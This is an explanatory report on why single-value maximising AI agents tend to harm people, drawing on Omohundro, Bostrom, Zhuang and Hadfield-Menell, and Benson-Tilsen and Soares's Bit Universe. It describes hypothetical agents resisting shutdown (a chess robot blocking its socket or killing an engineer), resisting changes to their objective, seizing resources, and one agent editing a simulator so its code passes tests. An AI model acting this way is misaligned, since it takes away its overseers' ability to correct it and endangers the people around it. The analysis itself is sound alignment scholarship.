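# Why an agent with a single value, such as self-preservation or efficiency, tends to cause harm

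## What it means for an agent to have one value

In decision theory, and in the artificial intelligence research that draws on it, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by the results it expects from them. People are agents, and so, more loosely, are companies and chess programs. A single-value agent is, roughly, one that ranks results by one feature of the world, such as the number of paperclips or how long the agent itself survives, and ignores everything else. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that such an agent, given enough ability, would probably do great harm to people, even if its value sounded harmless and nobody had built it to hurt anyone. Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from economics, where several ordinary words have narrower meanings.

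### Utility functions and maximisers

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A navigation app set to "fastest route" works as if it had a very simple utility function, the journey time with a minus sign in front, so a 20-minute trip scores higher than a 25-minute one. The numbers represent only which outcomes the agent prefers and by how much, so "utility" here doesn't mean usefulness or pleasure.

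The "by how much" is there because of uncertainty. An action rarely guarantees an outcome, so the agent has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The slogan of the theory, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

that is, the utility of each outcome $o$ times the chance of that outcome given the action, all added up. Eliezer Yudkowsky works through a case in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay of 2007. Someone's sister has pneumonia, and the choice is whether to give her penicillin. Her survival counts 1 and her death 0. With the drug she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3. Giving the drug therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for holding it back.

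A *maximiser* is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nearly everyone would act like one in the penicillin case, but a maximiser would make the same choice even if the two figures were 0.9 and 0.8999. The navigation app does this when it turns a driver off the main road to save four seconds. A driver who takes the first decent parking space without checking for a better one is not maximising, or at least not maximising the quality of the parking space.

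Suppose the faster route runs past a primary school. The extra traffic there is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes, while pursuing its goal, to something its utility function leaves out. The quiet and safety of the street are *omitted values*, things people care about that are missing from the function. An agent can foresee a side effect and still cause it. An app with perfect forecasts would still send cars past the school, because its utility function counts only travel time.

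### One number and one value

An agent that maximises a single number can still have several values. Someone with two job offers may score each one for pay, commute and how bearable the boss seems, then weight the scores and add them up to get one number. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, introduces the utility function to combine values in this way. A machine that should play both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other each time it chooses between them, and a utility function lets it do so by putting both on a common scale.

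In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a single number to each outcome. Omohundro illustrates the intuition with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, burning fuel without ending up any better off by his own preferences. Omohundro infers that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such loops. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives this kind of pressure less weight, at least for beliefs, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent ones. The theorem doesn't specify what the utility function depends on, so a saint and a miser could both satisfy its conditions.

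An agent that maximises a single number can still have more than one value. For example, one chess robot's utility might be the number of games it wins, and another's might be the number of games it wins minus 1,000 for every person it injures. An action that wins ten extra games and injures one bystander is worth +10 to the first robot and −990 to the second. The second robot values both winning and not injuring people. The argument about harm concerns agents like the first, which values only winning.

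A *single-value agent* is a maximiser whose utility depends on only one feature of the world. What counts as one feature is a little unclear. "How well human lives are going" is one phrase, but it covers health, freedom, friendship and much else, so an agent that maximised it (if anyone could define it) would not be single-valued in the sense meant here. The argument is about features that can be very high when almost everything people care about is gone. Small changes of wording can also change the feature. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. The robot plays chess if its utility is the number of games won, but if its utility is the number in the register, its best action is to keep raising that number without playing.

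### Final values and instrumental goals

A *final value* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps with a final value. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a person who wants chocolate, plans to drive to the supermarket for it, and so pockets the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, the person takes the keys back out but wants chocolate as much as before. An agent drops an instrumental goal once it no longer helps with a final value, and checking for this is usually the quickest way to tell the two apart.

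A person can value the same thing both as an end and as a means. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, gives the example of wanting to own a dog, which is an end and may also be a means to companionship. Most people value self-preservation in both ways. A mother who wants to live until her children are grown, but would die to save them, treats her survival partly as an instrumental goal. Someone who wants to go on living no matter what is left to live for treats survival as a final value. Bostrom points out that a designer could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its own survival, and that this agent would still have instrumental reasons to survive under a fairly wide range of conditions.

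Efficiency can also be valued either as a means or as an end. A haulage firm watches its fuel consumption because diesel costs money, and would stop watching if diesel were free. Some hobbyists, however, coast down hills with the air conditioning off to beat their own record for distance per litre, because they value the ratio for its own sake.

The rest of this report discusses three single-value agents. A *survival agent* values only its own continued existence. An *efficiency agent* values only output per unit of resources used. An *output maximiser* values only the total amount of some product, such as paperclips. It will usually protect itself and avoid waste, but only as a means to making more of the product.

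### Omohundro's four drives

The early arguments mostly concern agents of the last sort, for which survival and efficiency are means. Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the record of a lecture he gave in San Francisco in September 2007, describes rational agents as devices that convert resources into expected utility. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy in a form that can do work. Nearly every goal goes better with more of them, whether the agent is out to make money, prove theorems or bring about world peace. From this Omohundro derived four instrumental goals that he expected in almost any such agent, and he called them drives:

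- *Efficiency*: getting more out of the resources the agent already has, for instance through faster algorithms or compressed data.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding futures in which someone has switched the agent off, since in most of those its goals go unmet.
- *Acquisition*: obtaining more matter, energy and space. Omohundro traced most of the frightening scenarios to this one.
- *Creativity*: finding new ways to raise utility. He thought this might push an agent in a more human direction, even towards music and poetry.

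He feared that efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition would together make a machine behave like what people would recognise as an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He compared such a machine to a corporation required to maximise profit.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a "drive" in its abstract as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He observes that people with very different aims all fill in tax returns because not doing so brings trouble, though nobody has a drive to do it. He calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final values in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

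### The chess robot

Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players.

A chess robot expects to win 5,000 games over the coming year, but an engineer intends to unplug it tonight. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.) If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games. If it blocks the socket, and this has a 10 per cent chance of working, it can expect to win 500. Blocking the socket is the better action, and would be even with a 1 per cent chance of working. The robot resists because it can't win games without power, not because anyone programmed it to fear death. If the engineer looks likely to try again every evening, stopping the engineer for good is worth more games than guarding the socket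 each time, and, as Omohundro notes, nothing in the chess utility function counts against murder.

Money and computers would also help the robot win at chess. Faster hardware lets it search more deeply, and money buys hardware, chess books and lessons from strong players. The robot could get these things through trade or through theft, such as breaking into other people's computers or robbing a bank, and it would compare the options only by how many wins it expects each to bring. It would resist being made to play checkers too, because that would take time away from chess, and it might copy itself so that losing one machine would matter less.

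To such an agent, people are obstacles or owners of useful things. The robot has no grudge against the engineer, but it takes account of what the engineer does tonight because that affects the expected number of wins. The engineer's life as such doesn't affect that number, so even the engineer's death is a side effect by the definition given earlier.

Omohundro's example of the chess robot tells us little about ordinary chess engines, so the argument needs an explicit premise about how broad the agent's abilities are. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that algorithms written for a specific problem have no meaning outside the search space their designers defined. This is right for an ordinary chess engine, which searches only over positions on a board. More computing power gives it better moves but doesn't lead it to consider whether someone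 might switch it off. Omohundro's robot, by stipulation, has a model of the physical world, including sockets and banks, and searches over actions in that world.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) concedes another kind of exception. The drives do not apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but he considers these goals irrelevant to most real systems.

### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

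Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final value. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which need not include wisdom or kindness. Philosophers dispute the thesis, but if it is true, intelligence alone will not stop a chess robot that can outwit its engineers from putting chess above a person's life.

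Bostrom's best-known example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which supposes that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. The superintelligence's top goal is to make paperclips, so it turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

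The engineer was in danger because he might interfere, but this output maximiser would take everything from people even if they did nothing to stop it, because they live on, and are made of, matter that could go into factories. Bostrom states both dangers in a footnote to the 2012 paper: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He adds that such an agent might behave well for a long time. It would cooperate with people if that were the best way to get more of the one thing it valued, and it would stop as soon as it expected to get more by destroying them.

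### The argument in premises

The examples of the chess robot and the paperclip maker share a structure, and separating its steps helps because critics attack different ones. An agent might cause harm because others need the same resources or because others could interfere with it, and either reason might be enough on its own.

1. **One value.** The agent's utility depends on one feature of the world and on nothing else.
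2. **Maximisation.** The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however small the gain over the next best.
3. **Great capability.** The agent can model the world broadly, people included, and can carry out the plans it finds, against resistance if need be.
4. **Shared resources.** The matter, energy, space and computing power that would raise the one feature are also things that people need.
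5. **People able to interfere.** People could switch the agent off, alter its utility function or compete with it for resources.
6. **Therefore, harm.** Wherever it raises the one feature, the agent takes what people need and removes their power to interfere, and their losses count for nothing in its choice.

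## Why a maximiser sacrifices what its goal leaves out

The last step of that argument holds only if people's losses count for nothing, not just very little. Suppose the chess robot lost 0.001 points for every person it injured, instead of 1,000. That utility function is monstrous, but it still sets a limit, because the robot will not injure more than 1,000 people to win one more game. If the penalty were zero, there would be no limit on the number of people it would injure for that win.

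More generally, suppose an agent's utility is

$$U = g + w\,h$$

where $g$ is the thing the agent is after, $h$ is some good that people care about, and $w$ is the weight the agent gives to that good. The agent accepts a loss of $h$ whenever the gain in $g$ is bigger than $w$ times the loss. At $w = 0$ the only test is whether there is any gain at all, and a billionth of a paperclip would pass it.

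An agent that gives $h$ zero weight is indifferent to it, whereas a malicious agent would give it a negative weight. If nothing connects $h$ to $g$, the agent has no reason to change $h$.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of $n$ variables and its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those others. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

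A program asked to design the house that is cheapest to heat will probably remove the windows. Glass loses more heat than an insulated wall, so each bit of window removed improves the score, and nothing in the objective limits how much the program removes. The bathroom tiles could be any colour, because their colour doesn't affect the heating bill. Russell is therefore right to say "often", since an optimiser pushes a variable the objective leaves out to an extreme when doing so improves something the objective includes.

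### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this idea into theorems. In its model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and people want more of each. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once these are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

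People in the model can't change the world themselves. They give a robot an objective that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world until the objective is as high as it can go. A single-value agent is the case $J = 1$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the robot's objective leaves out is at its lower bound. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final. They call this result unsurprising and add that the final state might not be a bad one.

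Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is bad. Pick any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually push people below it, whichever attributes the objective mentions, provided that two things hold:

- Some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.
- For every utility level $u$, the states that the resources allow and that people rate at $u$ or above form a closed and bounded set. This condition is called compactness. Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction arrives somewhere either impossible or bad.

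Diminishing returns can ensure the compactness. They do so if the benefit people get per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are both simple sums over the attributes and that increasing an attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. To represent limited user attention and screen space, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best possible result is therefore 5 of each, for a total of 20. But community well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. If the other two drop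 to zero, revenue and engagement can reach about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. In the plotted run, utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends in a loss for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

### Ten units and two goods

A smaller example shows when the damage happens. Two goods, $x$ and $y$, share 10 units of a resource. People's utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each unit of either good is worth less to them than the one before. The world starts at $x = 4$, $y = 6$, and an agent that values only $x$ moves units from $y$ to $x$ until $y$ has none left. The last column of the table uses $\ln x + \ln y$ as people's utility instead.

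| $x$ | $y$ | $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ | $\ln x+\ln y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no floor |

At first people gain a little, because they had slightly too little $x$. They end at 3.16, well below where they started. Nearly a quarter of the fall comes from the last 0.1 added to $x$, when people lose 0.30 and the agent's score rises by about 1 per cent. Any person in charge would have stopped long before then, but the agent stops only when $x$ can't go any higher.

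The logarithm suits goods that people can't do without, such as drinking water. Each time the agent cuts $y$ to a tenth of its value, people lose another 2.3, and the agent can repeat the cut any number of times.

Here even a tiny weight on $y$ could help. An agent maximising $\ln x + 0.01 \ln y$ would stop at about $y = 0.1$, which is bad for people, but their loss is finite. An agent maximising the plain sum $x + 0.01y$ would still reduce $y$ to zero, since a unit of $x$ is always worth more to it than a unit of $y$. A small weight therefore protects a good only if the agent, like people, has diminishing returns.

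The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak to guarantee harm, because the lower bound on each good may limit the loss enough that people don't end up worse off. In his example, $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of two goods, neither can go below zero, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and people's utility is $x + y$. The world starts at $x = y = 2$, with utility 4. An agent that maximises $x$ ends at about $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$. People are slightly better off, because the starting point left a lot of the resources unused. If the world had started at $x = y = 3$, with utility 6, the same agent would have made them worse off.

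Neth argues that the condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a floor. The square-root version above has a floor at zero, and the agent still does harm. Neth's objection seems right, and it means that the theorem explains *unlimited* loss better than ordinary loss. For an ordinary loss, it is enough that people start somewhere decent and that their utility would be higher with some of the omitted good than with none.

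### What would stop the loss in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can gain from the robot if the set-up changes. One change is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it. Any rise in the objective then raises people's utility too, if they have written the objective properly for the attributes it mentions. But the robot may have little it can do under this restriction. In the ten-unit example it could do nothing, because $x$ can grow only if $y$ shrinks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to make a robot hold constant many things that nobody has listed.

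The other change is to let people watch the robot and, at regular intervals, replace its objective or switch it off. This alone doesn't guarantee that people benefit, since a robot might destroy an enormous amount of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$ before the first interval ends. In the worst case, the best people can do is switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that whatever the robot takes from unmentioned attributes goes into mentioned ones. People then gain as long as the objective always mentions the attributes where a little more would help them most, and the robot works slowly enough for them to keep up. At $x = 4$, $y = 6$, an extra unit of $x$ is worth about 0.25 to people and an extra unit of $y$ about 0.20, so "maximise $x$" is a good instruction. Somebody has to withdraw it at $x = 5$, because beyond that point it is no longer good.

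The two changes guarantee the best result only when combined. People repeatedly tell the robot which attribute they most need more of and which they need least. Each time, the robot gives up some of the second to get more of the first and holds everything else fixed, and the world converges on the best state the resources allow.

### Complexity and fragility

The model assumes that the objective will miss something. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this. He argues that an AI built to do the right thing without ever consulting people again would need a utility function containing a large amount of information, and that an AI that directly wanted something simple would not behave acceptably.

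Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* makes the stronger claim that leaving out a single component of human value can make the whole future worthless. He imagines a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. In this report's terms, its utility function lacks diminishing returns for repetition. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third values everything except conscious experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

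Complex things aren't necessarily fragile. A photograph holds a lot of information but survives the loss of a few hundred pixels, while a phone number holds very little and is useless with one digit wrong. Yudkowsky thinks several components of human value are like those digits, though he allows that "not every single blow will shatter all value". His essay mostly relies on his earlier posts for the argument, so its own case depends heavily on its examples.

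Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use mathematics to study an agent whose utility function nearly matches people's. In one example, a railway junction has two switches and so four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains collide. The agent gives the first three the same ratings as people do but rates the collision 1. Because that is its highest rating, a maximiser would choose the collision.

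Cross and colleagues prove that when the number of possible states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, one wrong score is enough to allow this kind of disaster. When states vary continuously, a disastrous utility function exists however closely the agent's must match people's, because it can have a thin spike of high utility at the worst point. They note that such functions needn't be likely and that the one in their proof isn't very natural. The result therefore supports the claim that a small error *can* ruin everything. To support Yudkowsky's claim that a future without detailed inheritance from human values *will* contain almost nothing of worth, one would also need to know which errors are probable.

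In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to estimate how much information a fixed objective that scores only outcomes must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue. Under their conditions, the minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs in reserve, since most will turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, whereas human preferences follow patterns, so someone who learns that people dislike a blackout in Leeds can make a good guess about one in Bradford. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value,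 but they still assume that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another, so their figures are probably too high.

### When an omission does no harm

Many omissions are harmless. In a discussion of the online post *On the fragility of values*, one objector pointed out that something can exist in large quantities without anyone maximising it, as carbon dioxide does in the modern world. The objector added that people value many things only as means, so leaving those out of an agent's final values would make no difference. The objector's example was autonomy, though many people would dispute that they value it only as a means.

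Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that every attribute requires resources, so every omitted value competes with the ones the goal mentions. This excludes by-products such as carbon dioxide, which don't compete. Things the agent needs don't compete either. Omohundro's chess robot aims to beat good players, so it has a reason to keep some of them fed and rested, at least until it can build better opponents, though this reason doesn't extend to people who play badly.

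Even when an omitted value does compete with the goal, losing it may not leave people worse off overall. Neth gives a case where $x$ and $y$ share 5 units and people's utility is $x + 2y$. An agent that values only $y$ drives $x$ to its minimum, and people get the best available result because each unit of $y$ is always worth twice as much to them as a unit of $x$. When both goods have diminishing returns, which is closer to how people value food and sleep, minimising $x$ no longer gives the best result.

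The outcome also depends on how hard the agent optimises. In the ten-unit example, an agent too weak to get past $x = 5$ would have left people slightly better off. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Pursuing an objective that contains very little information about what people want can still leave them better off than doing nothing would, if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites similar results from experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which stronger optimisation of a stand-in score first improved performance on the gold-standard measure and then reduced it.

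The effect of further optimisation depends partly on the errors in the objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats an objective as the true goal plus an error. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large amounts of real value, the highest-scoring outcomes are mostly those with the largest errors. Further optimisation then becomes useless in milder cases and harmful, possibly without limit, in worse ones.

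Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, have been benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. They also imagine a case where fixing it would be harder. A utility company tells a coding agent to reduce the number of outages on an energy grid while still passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing. The outage figures look excellent until there is a catastrophic blackout. The company could patch that loophole if it noticed in time, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

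Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy likewise depends on the robot letting people change its objective. A capable maximiser would try to stop them, just as the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers. People can therefore correct an agent most reliably while it is too weak to prevent them, which is also when mistakes in its objective do the least damage.

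## Why it takes resources from regions it does not care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot drains every omitted attribute because all the attributes in their model draw on one limited pool. Real-world resources may not all come from one pool. A paperclip factory in Nevada and a village in Norway don't obviously compete for anything, so an agent that wanted only to run the factory might never have a reason to touch the village. To test this idea, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled a world divided into separate regions, supposed that an agent cares nothing about one of them, and worked out when it would leave that region alone.

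### Regions, actions and resources

The universe in the model has $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$ and the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for it. The region's next state depends only on $s_i$ and $a_i$, so an action in one region does not directly change any other region.

The regions are connected only through the agent's stock of resources. At each step the agent divides its stock among the regions, and it can hold some back. What it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent's stock for the next step is whatever comes out of the regions plus whatever it held back.

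Resources in the model include not only energy and metal but also technologies, which the agent must have before it can turn one resource into another. Distance works similarly, because the agent's actions in a remote region can have no effect until it has spent the resources needed to reach it.

The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

$$U(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i)$$

The agent values only the final state of the universe. It knows what every action will do, so it has no probabilities to weigh and picks the feasible plan with the highest total utility.

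The agent is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value in every state. An agent indifferent to the village gives a thriving village and a crater the same score, so it acts there only for the effects on other regions.

### Cheap lunches and three theorems

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources that went into it, and at least one action brings in something new. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to start is a *free lunch*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. (Strictly, the panels qualify only if a single time step is long enough to make them and recover the energy, since the definition requires every step to return at least what it uses.) A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those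 plans leave idle.

By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to region $i$ and one of its best plans is compatible with a cheap lunch there, then at least one best plan takes resources from region $i$. Let $b$ be a compatible best plan that leaves the region alone, and let $c$ be the same plan with the lunch added. Because the lunch returns everything it borrows, the rest of $b$ can go ahead as before. The agent is also indifferent to what happens in region $i$, so $U(c)=U(b)$. The agent *may* therefore take the resources, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it will choose $c$ over $b$.

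Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent *must* take something. Let $u$ be the highest utility it can reach in the other regions without any resources from region $i$. Suppose that a compatible cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply what it needs for a plan $b$ in the other regions, with

$$U(b)>u$$

Then every best plan takes resources from region $i$, because a plan that leaves the region alone scores at most $u$ elsewhere, and region $i$ adds the same constant to the score of every plan.

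Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference, on the agent's own scale, between the best and the worst state that region $i$ could be in. If

$$U(b)>u+\Delta u_i$$

every best plan still takes resources from region $i$. The gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss even if the region went from its best state to its worst.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics is not difficult, and that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are useful because they show that anyone who expects an indifferent agent to leave the village alone must believe either that nothing in the village would yield more resources than the agent would spend taking it, or that the agent has no use for more resources.

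The theorems also prove less than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's word "seize" might suggest. One action that brings in new resources is enough to satisfy them, and that action could be buying timber from the villagers at a fair price. The theorems concern one agent with one given utility function. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists their paper among several attempts to prove the broader claim that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in that claim but perhaps little predictive use.

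### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show an agent taking almost all of a region's resources. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can *burn* a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also flip a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, which uses one unit of energy. Its utility is the number of 1s it ends up with, weighted by region.

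Suppose a universe has two regions of four cells each. The agent's own region starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to it. The human region starts as 1111, and each 1 there is worth $w$.

Let $w$ be zero. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it has to get energy from its own cells, so it burns two of them and flips the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the four human bits instead, it has enough energy to flip all four of its own cells and scores 4. It therefore burns the human region completely.

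The table gives the agent's best score for each number of human bits it might burn.

| Human bits burned | 1s in the agent's region | Score at $w=0$ | Score at $w=0.3$ | Score at $w=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

(Burning a single human bit gains the agent nothing. It needs two to get one more 1, because one replaces a cell of its own that it would have burned and the other pays for flipping that cell.)

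At a weight of 0.3, the agent values a human bit nearly a third as much as one of its own, which is more than token concern. It still burns all four human bits, because burning them is worth 4 to it and sparing them is worth only 3.2. At a weight of 0.6, it spares them all, because sparing them is then worth 4.4. The switch comes at 0.5, which matches Theorem 3. With $u=2$, $U(b)=4$ and $\Delta u_i=4w$, the theorem's condition is $4>2+4w$, or $w<0.5$.

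Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the zero-weight case more generally. As long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the human region has cells, every best plan burns either all of the human bits or all but one.

A high weight doesn't make the human region safe either. Suppose it starts as 1010, because the people there like that pattern. At a weight of 0.6, the agent burns both 0s, which are worth nothing to it, and leaves 1X1X. At a weight of 2, it burns three of its own cells and uses some of the energy to turn the human region into 1111. The pattern is lost in both cases because the agent cares about the number of 1s, not their arrangement. Similarly, an output maximiser that counts paperclips wherever they are cares about the village in Norway as a possible site for paperclips.

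So it matters what the agent values about the human region, as well as how much. The most obvious remedy, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary *New paper* (2015), is to build human values into the utility function. Giving the region a large weight by some other measure would not do that.

### Plenty of room elsewhere

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that people have nothing to fear from artificial intelligences, because AIs will leave the Earth and never look back. People can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, he says, whereas AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He compares this with humanity's departure from the East African Rift Valley, which he calls a terrible desert that nobody wants to return to.

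But people do go back to the Rift Valley when it has something they want. Kenya gets much of its electricity from geothermal wells there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler similarly. They allow that it may be easier to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt and to cool computers in space, but an agent could do both and still take the Earth's resources. To show that it would spare the Earth, one has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking them.

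Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that anyone can show this. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds on the order of 100 million joules of chemical energy. Burning all of that matter would therefore yield only about ten days' worth of sunlight. In the long run the agent would mostly want the light, which people need to grow crops.

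Plentiful resources elsewhere remove an indifferent agent's incentive to take human resources only if the agent can run out of uses for them, and a paperclip maximiser can't. Suppose that in a bigger Bit Universe the agent has 200 zeros in its own regions, and a lifeless asteroid belt holds another 100 bits that it values only as fuel. Without touching the human region, the agent can burn the 100 asteroid bits and 50 of its own, and end with 150 ones. If it also burns the four human bits, it can end with 152, the same gain of two ones as when there was no asteroid belt. If the agent had only four zeros to flip, the asteroids would supply all the energy it could use, and the human bits would add nothing.

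Tipler's argument is stronger if the agent cares slightly about people and has diminishing returns on its own goal. Let its utility be the logarithm of the number of 1s in its own regions, plus $w$ for each 1 in the human region. In the original eight-cell universe, $w$ has to be a little over 0.2 before the agent spares all four human bits. In the bigger universe, 0.004 is enough, because going from 150 to 152 1s hardly raises the logarithm. With that many resources, such an agent would leave people alone even if it barely cared about them. But if $w$ were exactly zero, it would still burn all four bits.

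### Trade instead of seizure

Other critics accept that the agent will want what people have, but expect it to trade for it. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall's chapter in a 2007 book on machine ethics, relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Hall concludes that AIs will always gain by trading with people, however much more productive than people they become.

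Hall's arithmetic is right, but it compares trading with Joe only to ignoring him. Suppose a machine can copy itself, and Joe's workshop and electricity would run a second copy. Trading with Joe saves the machine half an hour a day, enough time to make four widgets. The second copy would make 64 widgets a day. Unless getting rid of Joe takes a great deal of resources, a machine that gives his welfare no weight does better without him. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the general point that their agent will trade only as long as trading brings in more than force or any other means would.

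Hall makes a better argument from 2006 World Bank figures, that plundering a rich country would destroy most of what makes it rich. In high-income countries, natural resources made up only about 2 per cent of wealth per head, $9,531 out of $439,063. Most of the rest was intangible, such as education and the rule of law, and can't be carried off. But these intangibles are valuable to an agent that wants what educated people in a working society produce. If a machine can produce the same things more efficiently itself, it may want only the land and minerals. Hall also acknowledges that two agents with different goals will each do better by using a given resource for their own purposes, and that large differences in ability among AIs could weaken the pressure to cooperate.

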